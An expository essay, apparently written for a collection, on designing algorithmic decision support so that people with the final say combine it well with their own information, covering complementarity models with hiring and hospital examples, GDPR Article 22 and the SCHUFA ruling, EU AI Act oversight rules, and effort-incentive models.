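# Designing algorithmic recommendations for people who keep the final decision

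## The design problem when a person makes the final decision

Algorithmic decision support gives a person a computed estimate or a proposed action but leaves the decision to them. Judges see risk scores before they rule on pretrial release, doctors see the output of diagnostic software, recruiters see ranked lists of applicants, and caseworkers see a number beside a family's file. Here, the designer is the organisation that chooses what appears on the screen, and the decision-maker is the person who reads it and acts.

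The designer cares about the outcome but controls only the information the decision-maker receives. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out that people who build these algorithms often aim to predict outcomes, as though someone would carry out the output directly. When a person makes the final decision, a better prediction can still lead to worse decisions. The designer has to consider what that person already knows, what she wants, and how she will respond to the advice.

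### A hiring example

McLaughlin and Spiess use the example of a company that hires with the help of an algorithm. The numbers here are invented. The company has 200 applicants for a large intake of similar jobs. Half would turn out to be good workers and half bad, but nobody knows which. An algorithm reads each application file and gives a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the applicant would be good. To keep the arithmetic short, 100 applicants score 0.7 and the other 100 score 0.3. A manager then interviews everyone, and she alone decides whom to hire. Whatever their score, 70% of the good workers and 30% of the bad ones interview strongly.

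She can go wrong in two ways, by hiring a bad worker or by turning away a good one. Say a bad hire costs the company €30,000 and a missed good worker costs it €20,000. Write B for the cost of a bad hire, M for the cost of a missed good worker, and p for the probability that a given applicant is good. Hiring that applicant carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, because the hire is bad with probability 1 − p. Rejecting the applicant carries an expected loss of p × M. Hiring is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × B is no larger than p × M, and rearranging gives the threshold rule:

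p ≥ B / (B + M)

Here that is 30,000 / 50,000, or 0.6, so the company should hire anyone whose chance of being good is at least 60%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they were equal, it would be 0.5. If a missed good worker cost €90,000, it would drop to 0.25, and the company should then hire many people who probably won't be good. McLaughlin and Spiess write the same rule more compactly by setting the value of a good worker to 1 and the cost of hiring anyone to c, which makes the threshold c.

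The rule determines what to do with a given probability but not whose probability to use, which is where the algorithm and the manager differ.

### What the score and the interview each contribute

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. For example, scores are calibrated if 70 of the 100 applicants scored 0.7 are good workers and 30 of the 100 scored 0.3 are. If only 50 of the first group were good, their score would be too high, and a manager who trusted it would hire a group she should turn away. But calibrated scores aren't always useful. An algorithm that gave all 200 applicants a score of 0.5 would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are good, but it wouldn't help the manager choose between them.

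Nor does calibration mean that the score is the last word on any one applicant. The manager has private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome and that the algorithm lacks. In this example it is the interview. McLaughlin and Spiess mention things that a manager might pick up in conversation, such as an applicant's interest in an area into which the company plans to expand. The algorithm has private information too if it draws on data that the manager never looks at. Putting the score and the interview together sorts the applicants into four groups:

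| | Strong interview | Weak interview |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 | 58 applicants, 49 good (84%) | 42 applicants, 21 good (50%) |
| Score 0.3 | 42 applicants, 21 good (50%) | 58 applicants, 9 good (16%) |

The quickest way to calculate these figures is with odds. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the applicant is good. A strong interview is 7/3 times as common among good workers as among bad ones, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. Two favourable pieces of evidence together give a higher probability than either one alone, which a manager would miss if she averaged her own 70% with the algorithm's 70%. Multiplying is valid here only because the interview and the score are separate evidence. If the manager's impression came mostly from the same CV that the algorithm used, multiplying would count the CV twice.

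If the company followed the algorithm automatically, it would hire only the applicants scored 0.7. McLaughlin and Spiess call this rule the automation benchmark. It leads to 30 bad hires and 30 missed good workers, at a cost of €1.5 million. A manager with no algorithm would hire the 100 applicants who interviewed strongly, with the same number of each error and the same cost. If the decision used both the score and the interview, only the 58 people in the top-left group would clear 60% and be hired. That would mean 9 bad hires and 51 missed good workers, at a cost of €1.29 million.

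That last result is called complementarity, meaning that the assisted decision beats both the person alone and the algorithm alone. It is possible because the person and the algorithm have complementary expertise, with each holding something useful that the other lacks. All three ways of deciding make exactly 60 mistakes, so the gain comes entirely from replacing serious mistakes with less serious ones. Counting mistakes without weighting them by seriousness would show no benefit from the algorithm.

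Complementary expertise makes the gain possible, but the manager can miss it by following the algorithm too much or too little. Over-adherence means following the algorithm more than its information justifies. For example, she might hire everyone scored 0.7, including the 42 whose interviews went badly. Those 42 each have a 50% chance of being good, which is below the threshold. By hiring them, the company gains 21 good workers, worth €420,000, but also makes 21 bad hires, which cost €630,000. It ends up €210,000 worse off and back at €1.5 million.

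Under-response means moving an estimate less towards the algorithm's score than its information justifies. After a strong interview, the manager puts an applicant's chances at 70%. She then sees a score of 0.3, which should lower her estimate to 50%, but she lowers it only to 65% and hires the applicant. If she does this with all 42 such applicants, the company again pays €1.5 million, the same as without the algorithm. Both failures are common enough that complementarity is the exception in published work. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared the person, the algorithm and the pair. The pair performed best in 16 of them.

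### What the designer can choose

The most obvious choice is full disclosure, which means showing the manager the score on every case. She then has all the information the algorithm can offer and must combine it with her interview herself. The designer can also coarsen the score by reporting only "high fit" or "low fit". If the score has only two possible values, there is nothing to coarsen, but most real systems produce a continuous range, so someone has to choose the cutoff for "high".

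The algorithm can also propose an action. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend not hiring them, or make no recommendation. Suppose a manager follows every recommendation she gets and relies on her interview when she gets none (her choice in such a case is her active decision). If the algorithm recommends according to the automation benchmark, she hires all 100 high scorers and the cost is €1.5 million. If it recommends rejecting the low scorers and makes no recommendation on the high scorers, she rejects the first group and decides on the second by interview, and the cost falls to €1.29 million. The data and the manager are the same, but the result is better because the algorithm makes no recommendation in the cases where her interview could change the decision.

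This depends heavily on the manager. A manager who reads silence as approval will hire all 100 high scorers, and the gain disappears. McLaughlin and Spiess also stress that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule behind it. A "hire" recommendation is of little use if the algorithm gives it to every applicant, and a manager who notices this will stop paying attention to it. So a designer cannot assume that managers would respond to one system as they did to another.

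Pay and audits can change the decision-maker's motives. A manager may not weigh hiring mistakes as the company does, because everyone can see a bad hire on her team, but nobody learns about the good worker she turned away. If she considers a bad hire nine times as bad as a missed good one, her threshold is 0.9. Even the best group in the table reaches only 84%, so she hires no one. The company loses 100 good workers, at a cost of €2 million. Displaying the score better won't fix that, but a bonus for each good hire might. An audit of a sample of her decisions might also help, although hires are much easier to audit than rejections because rejected applicants leave no record of how they would have performed.

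The designer cannot choose the manager's decisions. It could let the algorithm decide some cases instead, for instance by rejecting all low scorers (selective automation), but in every remaining case the manager can use the information she sees however she likes.

### Why organisations leave the decision to people

Part of the reason, as the table shows, is that the interview is worth €210,000 to the company, and an algorithm that uses only application files cannot provide that value. This argument weakens as the data improve, and it does not apply where people add nothing to the score.

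Accountability is a different kind of reason. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan wants to know why, and wants somebody to answer for it. A dispute in Germany shows how easily accountability can be lost. SCHUFA, a credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely consumers are to repay. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her, and she asked the agency to explain. It told her the score and outlined its method, but declined to reveal the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Those partners generally do not know how the score is calculated.

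The EU's highest court heard her case, and its judgment became a leading ruling on what counts as a human decision. The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the result. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of such a decision, so a company that let its algorithm reject the 100 low scorers outright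 would need one of the three exceptions.

Having the manager sign the rejections may not take the company outside Article 22. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention", and on a literal reading one signature might count as intervention. The Court of Justice of the EU took a stricter line in *Case C-634/21* (7 December 2023). The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score with that determining role is an automated decision under Article 22, even though a separate firm makes the final choice. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise circumvent the article by treating the score as mere preparation. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle,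 which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

The Court's case is close to the situation of a company that buys applicant scores from an outside vendor. It is less like that of a company that runs its own algorithm, since the Court was worried about circumvention in an arrangement with three parties. Either way, over-adherence to the score now creates a legal risk as well as leading to bad hires, because the closer managers come to following the score every time, the harder it is to argue that a person made the decision.

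The GDPR is under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments. Talks with the European Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks conclude.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in its current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. These people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the output. The article has no matching clause on relying too little on it. It protects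 the power to override, but there is a good deal of evidence that people use this power badly.

A system can fall under the Act even when a person makes the final decision. Hiring tools, for example, are in the high-risk class. One of the European Commission's published examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

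These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

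## Models of advice: why the best prediction is not the best recommendation

In the hiring example, the company did better when the algorithm made no recommendation for high scorers than when it recommended the decision it would have made on its own. But that example had only two scores, and the manager followed every recommendation without considering what it implied. McLaughlin and Spiess introduced a more general model in 2022, and their later work builds on it. In this model, the decision-maker works out what a recommendation implies and combines it with what she already knows. She may also dread being wrong after going against the recommendation.

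Economists call this a principal–agent model, with the designer as the principal and the decision-maker as the agent.

### The steps of the model

Take a doctor who has to either send a patient home or keep them in hospital. Sending the patient home is the risky action and keeping them in is the safe one. If she keeps in a patient who would have been fine, the hospital bears a cost c_I. If she sends home a patient who then deteriorates, it bears a cost c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. Events then run in this order:

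1. The designer fixes a rule that turns whatever the algorithm learns into one of two recommendations, "send home" or "keep in". The doctor knows the rule.
2. The algorithm observes its signal, M, and the doctor observes hers, H. Neither sees the other's.
3. The algorithm issues the recommendation that the rule prescribes.
4. The doctor estimates the chance of a bad outcome from H and the recommendation together, and decides.

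She keeps the expected cost as low as possible by sending the patient home whenever the chance of a bad outcome is no more than

c_I / (c_I + c_II)

This is the threshold rule from the hiring example, reversed because it now applies to the probability of a bad outcome. So far the doctor and the hospital want the same thing, so any problem with the advice comes from the information in it.

### Two signals between 0 and 1

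Suppose that H and M are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the outcome is bad when H + M is at least 1. Neither the doctor nor the algorithm can be sure of the outcome alone, but the two signals together determine it. Let c_I be 1 and c_II be 3, which puts the threshold at 1/4. These costs are illustrative, and the loss figures are calculated from the model.

The doctor deciding alone knows only her own signal, H. If H is 0.2, the outcome will be bad only if M is 0.8 or more, which has a probability of 0.2. In general, the probability of a bad outcome equals H, so she sends home everyone with H up to 1/4. Of all patients, 1/32 go home and deteriorate, for a loss of 3 each, and 9/32 stay in needlessly, for a loss of 1 each. Her average loss is 12/32, or 0.375 per patient. The problem is symmetric in H and M, so the algorithm acting alone would send home everyone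 with M up to 1/4, and its average loss would also be 0.375.

Now let the algorithm advise the doctor. It recommends "send home" when M is at or below some cutoff m, and "keep in" otherwise. After "send home", the doctor knows that M lies between 0 and m. If H is below 1 − m, the patient will certainly be fine. She is in doubt only when H falls in the top stretch of the scale, which has width m, and within that stretch the chance of a bad outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1. That is the problem she faced alone, on a smaller scale. Only a share m of patients get this recommendation, and she is in doubt about only a share m of those, so they contribute 0.375 × m² to the loss. The same reasoning applies to "keep in", and the total is

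Loss = 0.375 × [m² + (1 − m)²]

If the algorithm recommends what it would do itself, m is 1/4 and the loss is 0.234, which is lower than when either the doctor or the algorithm decides alone. The loss is lowest when m is 1/2. It is then 0.1875, a fifth less, so the best rule for advising differs from the best rule for deciding.

An algorithm deciding alone for patients has to allow for a missed deterioration being three times as bad as a needless stay, so it keeps three-quarters of them in. The doctor makes that allowance herself when she decides, so she doesn't need it in the advice. She needs information about M, and a "keep in" recommendation that goes to three-quarters of patients provides little. A cutoff of 1/2 halves the range of M whichever recommendation she gets, and in this example it is the best cutoff whatever the relative harm of the two errors.

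Under the better rule, the algorithm recommends "send home" when M is 0.4, even though it would keep the patient in if it were deciding. The doctor therefore has to treat the recommendation as a report that M is in the lower half. She overrides the better rule in 25% of cases, against about 19% under the rule with the cutoff at 1/4, so a hospital that judged its software by how often doctors complied would choose the worse rule.

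All this concerns coarse advice. If the doctor saw M itself, she would add it to H and never make a mistake. Dividing the scale into k equal ranges reduces the loss to 0.375 / k, which falls towards zero as k grows. The choice of cutoff therefore matters mainly where the screen shows only a proposed action, such as "jail" or "don't jail", or where people don't use the score well.

### When going against advice costs extra

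The model then adds recommendation dependence, which is an extra personal cost of being wrong after going against a recommendation. Write Δ_II for the extra cost to the doctor if she sends a patient home against a "keep in" and the patient deteriorates. Write Δ_I for the extra cost if she keeps someone in against a "send home" and the patient would have been fine. The hospital bears neither cost, but both change what she does. The highest chance of a bad outcome at which she will send a patient home is now

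after "keep in": c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after "send home": (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

Suppose only the first kind of deviation carries an extra penalty, and Δ_II is 4. After a "keep in" recommendation, her threshold falls from 1/4 to 1/8. She then keeps in a patient whose chance of deteriorating she correctly puts at 20%, although the hospital would want that patient sent home.

Over-adherence wastes the doctor's private information when what she saw at the bedside should have changed the decision but didn't. The decision then uses only the information the algorithm already had. If Δ_II grows without limit, she follows every "keep in" recommendation, and her own signal has no effect on the decisions for those patients.

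The extra penalty for going against the algorithm and being wrong matters most in hard cases. A doctor who is certain of the outcome runs no risk of being wrong, so she can ignore the penalty. If she could easily be wrong either way, agreeing with the algorithm may become her main consideration. The model therefore predicts that people with less experience, or less information about a case, will follow recommendations more closely.

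In the uniform example, an unlimited Δ_II changes the loss to 0.375 × m² + 0.5 × (1 − m)². The second term is larger because every patient with a "keep in" recommendation now stays, including all those who would have been fine without staying. A cutoff of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.219. The best cutoff rises to 4/7, which lowers the loss to 0.214 and the share of patients with a "keep in" recommendation from 50% to 43%. When people follow one recommendation too readily, the designer should give it less often, because each time it appears they set aside some of what they know. The gain from adjusting the cutoff is small, though, and the general result holds only under regularity conditions and for modest extra costs.

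Advice can also be worse than none. With an unlimited Δ_II, this happens in the example once the algorithm recommends "keep in" for more than six patients in seven. It happens more easily if both kinds of deviation carry an unlimited extra penalty, because the doctor then follows every recommendation. A cutoff of 1/2, which was ideal for a doctor who faced no extra penalty, now produces a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.375 without advice. Because the recommendation now settles the decision, the designer does best to return to the cutoff the algorithm would use if it were deciding alone, 1/4, which brings the loss back to 0.375.

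No choice of cutoff helps when the algorithm is much less accurate than the doctor. Suppose half of all patients will deteriorate, either kind of error carries a loss of 1, and the doctor is right 90% of the time and the algorithm 60%. When they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the doctor is right. She will still follow the algorithm if being wrong against its recommendation adds more than 5 to the ordinary loss of 1, and the hospital then gets 60% of its decisions right instead of 90%. If the extra loss is higher still, no way of assigning the two recommendations does as well as giving her no advice. This could not happen without recommendation dependence, because a doctor who interpreted the advice correctly could always disregard it.

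*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) contains a related result for numerical advice. An advisor wants the decision-maker to end up at a target. If the advisor thinks the advice alone determines the decision, the best advice is the target itself. If the decision-maker has a prior opinion, the advisor should correct for the gap between that opinion and the target, and should also counteract whatever a personal AI assistant recommends to her. For example, if she gives equal weight to her own estimate of 40 and to the advice, an advisor who wants her to reach 60 has to say 80. This overstatement works only while she takes the number at face value. The doctor in the 2022 model knows the rule that generates the recommendations she receives and would adjust for it, so the designer can influence her only through how much she learns and what she loses by disagreeing.

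### Silence as a third message

The designer can also have the algorithm give no recommendation for some patients. Suppose it recommends "send home" when M is low and "keep in" when M is high, and gives no recommendation in between. Suppose too that the doctor faces no extra penalty when there is no recommendation, since she cannot go against one she never received.

Giving no recommendation for some patients would help even a doctor with no recommendation dependence, because three messages convey more than two. The best cutoffs for her are 1/3 and 2/3, which reduce the loss from 0.1875 to 0.125. With an unlimited Δ_II, the best cutoffs rise to 4/11 and 8/11, so only 27% of patients get a "keep in", and the loss falls from 0.214 to 0.136.

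| What the doctor receives | Loss with no extra cost | Loss with an unlimited extra cost for erring against "keep in" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two recommendations, cutoff at 1/4 | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Two recommendations, best cutoff | 0.1875 (at 1/2) | 0.214 (at 4/7) |
| Two recommendations and silence, best cutoffs | 0.125 (at 1/3 and 2/3) | 0.136 (at 4/11 and 8/11) |
| M itself | 0 | 0 |

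Silence helps a doctor who fears going against advice slightly more than one who doesn't, lowering her loss by 0.078 rather than 0.0625. About four-fifths of her benefit therefore comes from having a third message at all, and the rest from the reduced pressure on her. A designer who could give her equally fine information in another way would get most of the benefit without using silence.

In the model, if silence carries no extra penalty, some rule with all three messages available does at least as well as the doctor alone and at least as well as the algorithm alone. Two recommendations without silence lack this guarantee. One possible three-message rule is for the algorithm to always stay silent, in which case the doctor does as well as she would alone. Another is for it to always recommend its own best decision. The pair then does at least as well as the algorithm would alone, because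 recommendation dependence makes the doctor too slow to deviate, never too quick, so her evidence is strong enough to justify it when she does. The best three-message rule does at least as well as either of these. This guarantees only that the pair does no worse than its better member, which falls short of complementarity.

If silence really carries no penalty, a designer facing a doctor who obeys every "keep in" could drop that recommendation. The algorithm would recommend "send home" when M is at most 1/2 and otherwise stay silent, and the loss would return to 0.1875, lower than the 0.214 achievable with both recommendations. But the doctor knows the rule, so she knows that silence means high risk, and a lawyer reading the file afterwards would know it too. If both treat silence as a warning, the penalty returns. Silence is safest when it covers the middle of the range, where it doesn't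 suggest either action.

For a designer who wants to guard against the worst case, the 2022 model supports recommending an action only when the algorithm is confident that following it would improve on the person's unaided choice. In all other cases, the person has to make an active decision. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this to reduce distortion where people know better than the algorithm, and they have since tested selective recommendations in an online hiring experiment.

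### Why people might fear going against advice

Institutions are one reason a bad outcome can be worse for a decision-maker who went against the recommendation. Bad outcomes often lead to an investigation, and the investigator will see the recommendation. A doctor facing a malpractice suit has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if the software advised otherwise. A manager can more easily explain a poor hire if every indicator was favourable at the time. Judges explain their rulings in writing, and people who evaluate their reasoning may already know how the case turned out. Bail records offer some evidence that recommendations shift blame in this way.

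These pressures are lopsided. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but the test rarely leads to a lawsuit. Nobody observes the mistake when a judge jails a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, or when a good applicant is rejected. The institutional account therefore suggests that Δ_II is usually the larger of the two, and that people follow the recommendations "keep in", "detain" and "reject" too often.

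The other source is psychological. Under prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, people judge results against a reference point, and losses relative to that point weigh more heavily than equal gains. Suppose the doctor's reference point is whatever would have happened had she followed the recommendation. If she follows it and things go wrong, she has lost nothing relative to that point. If she goes against it and is wrong, she feels a loss, which she multiplies by some factor λ greater than 1. If she goes against it and is right, she feels a gain at its ordinary value. With p as the chance of a bad outcome, she will defy a "keep in" only if

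p × λ × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I

This behaviour matches the basic model with Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. For the other recommendation, the equivalent is (λ − 1) × c_I. Loss aversion therefore adds a larger penalty to the error that was already worse.

The safe recommendation can distort decisions less even though it adds more to the loss from an error. In the uniform example with λ = 2, the extra loss is 3 for wrongly going against "keep in" and 1 for wrongly going against "send home". But "keep in" lowers the doctor's threshold only from 0.25 to 0.14, while "send home" raises it from 0.25 to 0.40. The best cutoff is about 0.49, so the designer should be very slightly sparing with "send home". The case for limiting the safe recommendation therefore rests more on unequal blame than on loss aversion, and a designer would have to find out which recommendation people over-follow.

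Some organisations add a burden of their own by making staff justify every override, so disagreeing means extra work for the doctor even when she turns out to be right. Her thresholds shift similarly, but she may now follow a recommendation she knows is wrong to avoid the trouble. This burden isn't always harmful. If she weighs the two errors differently from the hospital, some pressure to comply could bring her decisions closer to those it wants, although the hospital would still lose the use of some of her knowledge.

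### Scores on a continuous scale

Showing the score removes the problem of coarse advice, but people may still be afraid to go against the score. A doctor who sees a high risk score may treat it as an instruction to act, even though the screen shows no recommendation.

The uniform example cannot show this, because a doctor who knows both signals is certain of the outcome. In a second example, H and M are as before, but the chance of a bad outcome is (H + M) / 2, so some doubt remains even when both signals are known. Either error gives a loss of 1. The algorithm's score is its estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, which runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the score, the doctor's average loss is 0.375. If she sees the score and has no recommendation dependence, she sends patients home when H + M is at most 1, and her average loss falls to 0.333, the lowest that the two signals allow.

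Suppose that sending a patient home when the score is above 0.5 carries an extra penalty of 2 if the patient deteriorates. For those patients, her threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4. They all have a chance of deteriorating above 1/4, so she keeps them all in, whatever she saw at the bedside. The loss rises to 0.354.

The designer can improve on this by withholding scores near the middle. Suppose the doctor reads a missing score as 0.5, the average of the withheld scores, and feels no pressure either way. The best symmetric band to withhold then runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, covers 41% of patients, and lowers the loss to 0.340. That undoes about two-thirds of the damage. Patients with scores just above 0.5 benefit because the doctor goes back to using her own signal. Patients just below 0.5 fare slightly worse, since she had been using their scores well.

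Withholding a score takes information away from the doctor, whereas silence alongside two recommendations gave her an extra message. Without recommendation dependence, withholding a useful score could only make her decisions worse, so the case for withholding depends on evidence that people defer to scores too much. It also depends on how they interpret a missing score. If the algorithm withheld only its highest scores, staff would soon learn that a blank meant a high score.

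The model also implies that designers do better to leave out the recommended action when a system already displays a risk score. The score gives the doctor all the algorithm's information about the risk, so the recommended action adds none, but it can still make her afraid to disagree.

### Misread rules and unknown motives

The results above assume that the doctor knows the rule behind the recommendation and draws the right conclusion from it. Real users may assume that the recommendation is simply the decision the algorithm would make. Suppose the designer has set the cutoff at 1/2, but the doctor believes it is 1/4. She then takes "send home" as much stronger reassurance than it is, and the loss is 0.266, compared with 0.234 if the cutoff really were 1/4. The adjusted cutoff is better only for users who have been told how it works and understand it. For others, the ordinary cutoff may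 be safer.

To choose the best cutoffs, the designer needs to know how the two signals relate to each other and to the outcome, but nobody records the doctor's signal. The designer also needs to know the doctor's extra costs, which are in her head. In the uniform example, the best single cutoff is 1/2 with no recommendation dependence, 4/7 if she obeys every "keep in", and 1/4 if she obeys every recommendation. A designer who knows only that people follow the algorithm too much therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower the cutoff.

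In their later framework, McLaughlin and Spiess describe each case by the active decision the person would make and whether she would comply with a recommendation, and no longer try to model her motives. They assume that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction, so it changes the result only when it differs from her active decision and she complies. If past data show what people decided unaided and how each case would have turned out under either action, a designer can estimate how well a rule would perform if people followed its recommendations and otherwise decided as before. Without observing people use the rule, the designer would find it much harder to estimate how far they would depart from that behavior.

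## Models of incentives: effort and conflicting goals

A decision-maker usually has to work for her private information, by preparing an interview properly or reading a file to the end, whereas the models so far assume she already has it. An algorithm that often provides the answer gives her less reason to do this work. An organisation that improves its algorithm can therefore lose some of the knowledge it relied on her to supply.

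### How a better algorithm reduces effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts a 1997 model of authority within firms by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Suppose a company has one post to fill. One candidate is best for the company, another is the one the manager would prefer, and a third would be bad for both. At first nobody knows which candidate is which, and the third would be so bad that both the company and the manager would rather leave the post empty than choose at random.

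Hiring the best candidate for the company is worth B to the company and β × b to the manager. Hiring the manager's favourite is worth b to her and α × B to the company. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. When α is high, the company loses little if the manager's favourite is hired instead of its own. When β is high, the same is true for the manager if the company's best candidate is hired. An empty post is worth nothing to either.

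The manager chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that she finds out what the candidates are worth. The algorithm finds out with probability E, its reliability, and then proposes the company's best candidate. She knows E, but she has to choose her effort before she sees what the algorithm found. If she has the final say, she hires her favourite when her own search succeeds. When only the algorithm's search succeeds, she accepts its candidate, and otherwise she leaves the post empty. The company can therefore expect

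e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

A successful search gains the manager b, but some of the time the algorithm would have found her a candidate worth β × b anyway. She keeps increasing her effort until the cost of a little more equals

(1 − E × β) × b

This falls as the algorithm becomes more reliable, and it falls faster if she is happy with what the algorithm proposes.

For example, suppose that effort e lowers her payoff by e² / 2, that B, b and β are all 1, and that α is 0.8. Her effort is then 1 − E.

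| Algorithm's reliability | Manager's effort | Company's payoff when she decides |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

An algorithm with a reliability of 0.4 leaves the company a fifth worse off than no algorithm. Without it, the manager always finds out about the candidates. With it, neither her effort nor the algorithm reveals this information in 24% of cases, and the post stays empty. The manager's own payoff, after the cost of effort, still rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The company gains only if the algorithm's reliability exceeds 0.8.

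The table assumes that the manager always decides. If the company hired the algorithm's candidate whenever there was one, and the manager's otherwise, it would get 0.688 rather than 0.64 at a reliability of 0.4. Having the final say doesn't motivate her here, because with β at 1 she is just as happy with the algorithm's choice as with her own. If β were 0.2, her effort would be 0.92 with the final say and 0.6 without it, and the company would get 0.768 by leaving the decision to her. This is a reason to leave decisions to people even when the algorithm shares the organisation's goals more closely, but only if those people care who decides.

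### The case for a deliberately worse tool

Athey and colleagues sort algorithms into four types, according to who should decide and whether the company gains from improving the algorithm:

| | Better algorithm preferred | Worse algorithm preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is reliable enough to take over the decision. Augmentation AI is weaker, and it helps a manager whose goals are close to the company's and whose effort hardly depends on the tool. When effort depends heavily on the tool, the company may prefer a worse one. If the algorithm makes the decision, the company can make it less reliable than it could be, so that the manager keeps looking for what it misses. If the manager decides, the company can bias the algorithm towards candidates she would dislike, so that she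 works harder to avoid having to accept one.

In the worked case, biasing the algorithm is never the company's best option. The company does better to withdraw the algorithm if its reliability is below 0.8 and to keep it accurate if its reliability is above 0.8. Bias can help when the manager is less motivated. Suppose b is 0.5, so she makes only half the effort even without an algorithm. The company gets 0.40 with no algorithm and 0.52 with an accurate one of reliability 0.4. If the algorithm instead proposes candidates worth 0.8 to the company and only a fifth of b to her, her effort rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and the company gets 0.541. The gain is small, and the company could get 0.544 by letting the accurate algorithm decide.

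The scheme also depends on what the manager believes, because her effort responds to the reliability she expects. A company that secretly worsened its algorithm would get worse proposals and no extra effort. It would do better to understate the algorithm's reliability. With β and b back at 1, a company whose algorithm has a reliability of 0.6 gets 0.68 if the manager knows this, and 0.76 if she believes the figure is 0.2. But she can discover the lie by counting how often the algorithm finds a candidate, and she would then have little reason to believe the company's description of its next tool. The scheme also harms applicants, since some of the deliberately poor proposals will go through when her own search fails.

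The effect of advice also depends on when the person sees it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who reads the advice first and then decides how much more to investigate. They assume that she interprets the advice correctly and that investigating takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes. If there are only two possibilities, such as a good or a bad applicant, advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions. She may stop investigating sooner, but the advice makes up for what she would have found. Under these assumptions, a company whose managers see the score before they prepare the interview has no reason to make the score worse.

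Advice can do harm when there are three possibilities. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. One patient in ten is severely ill and gains 3 from treatment, three in ten are mildly ill and gain 1, and six in ten have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Without advice, the doctor orders tests, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient.

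Now a tool identifies every severe case perfectly, and she treats those patients. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the rest, and further tests are no longer worth her effort, so she treats none of them. The mildly ill patients her tests would have identified therefore go untreated. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but she is better off than before once her effort is subtracted. Whether the tool has done harm overall depends on how much the hospital values her time.

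A tool that also separated the mildly ill from those whom treatment would harm would remove the loss, so a worse tool isn't the obvious remedy here either. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. They suggest that organisations track follow-up tests and reviews of records as well as final decisions, because a drop in checking may be the first sign of trouble.

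How much this matters depends on how strongly real people respond. Experimenters have measured a loss of effort among recruiters, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found less effort among fact-checkers who saw confident predictions.

### Paying people to check

Instead of worsening the tool, the organisation can pay for effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the algorithm's answer or work the case out herself at a cost k. She earns R if the final answer is right and loses L if it is wrong. She accepts the algorithm's answer whenever

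algorithm's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − k / (R + L)

If R and L are both 1 and k is 0.2, she will defer to an algorithm that is right 80% of the time even on a case where she would be right 89% of the time. She knows she is the better judge, but the improvement isn't worth the effort. Doubling both R and L halves the accuracy gap she tolerates, from 10 percentage points to 5.

Paying a person for accuracy becomes expensive as the algorithm improves, because most answers will be right whether or not she checks them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calculates how expensive. Suppose the algorithm is wrong with probability p, and a checker who makes an effort e catches a fraction e of its errors but dislikes the effort as much as losing e² / 2 in pay. If the company pays her R for each correct answer, she does best by choosing e = R × p. For her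 to catch half the errors, the company must pay 5 per correct answer when the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

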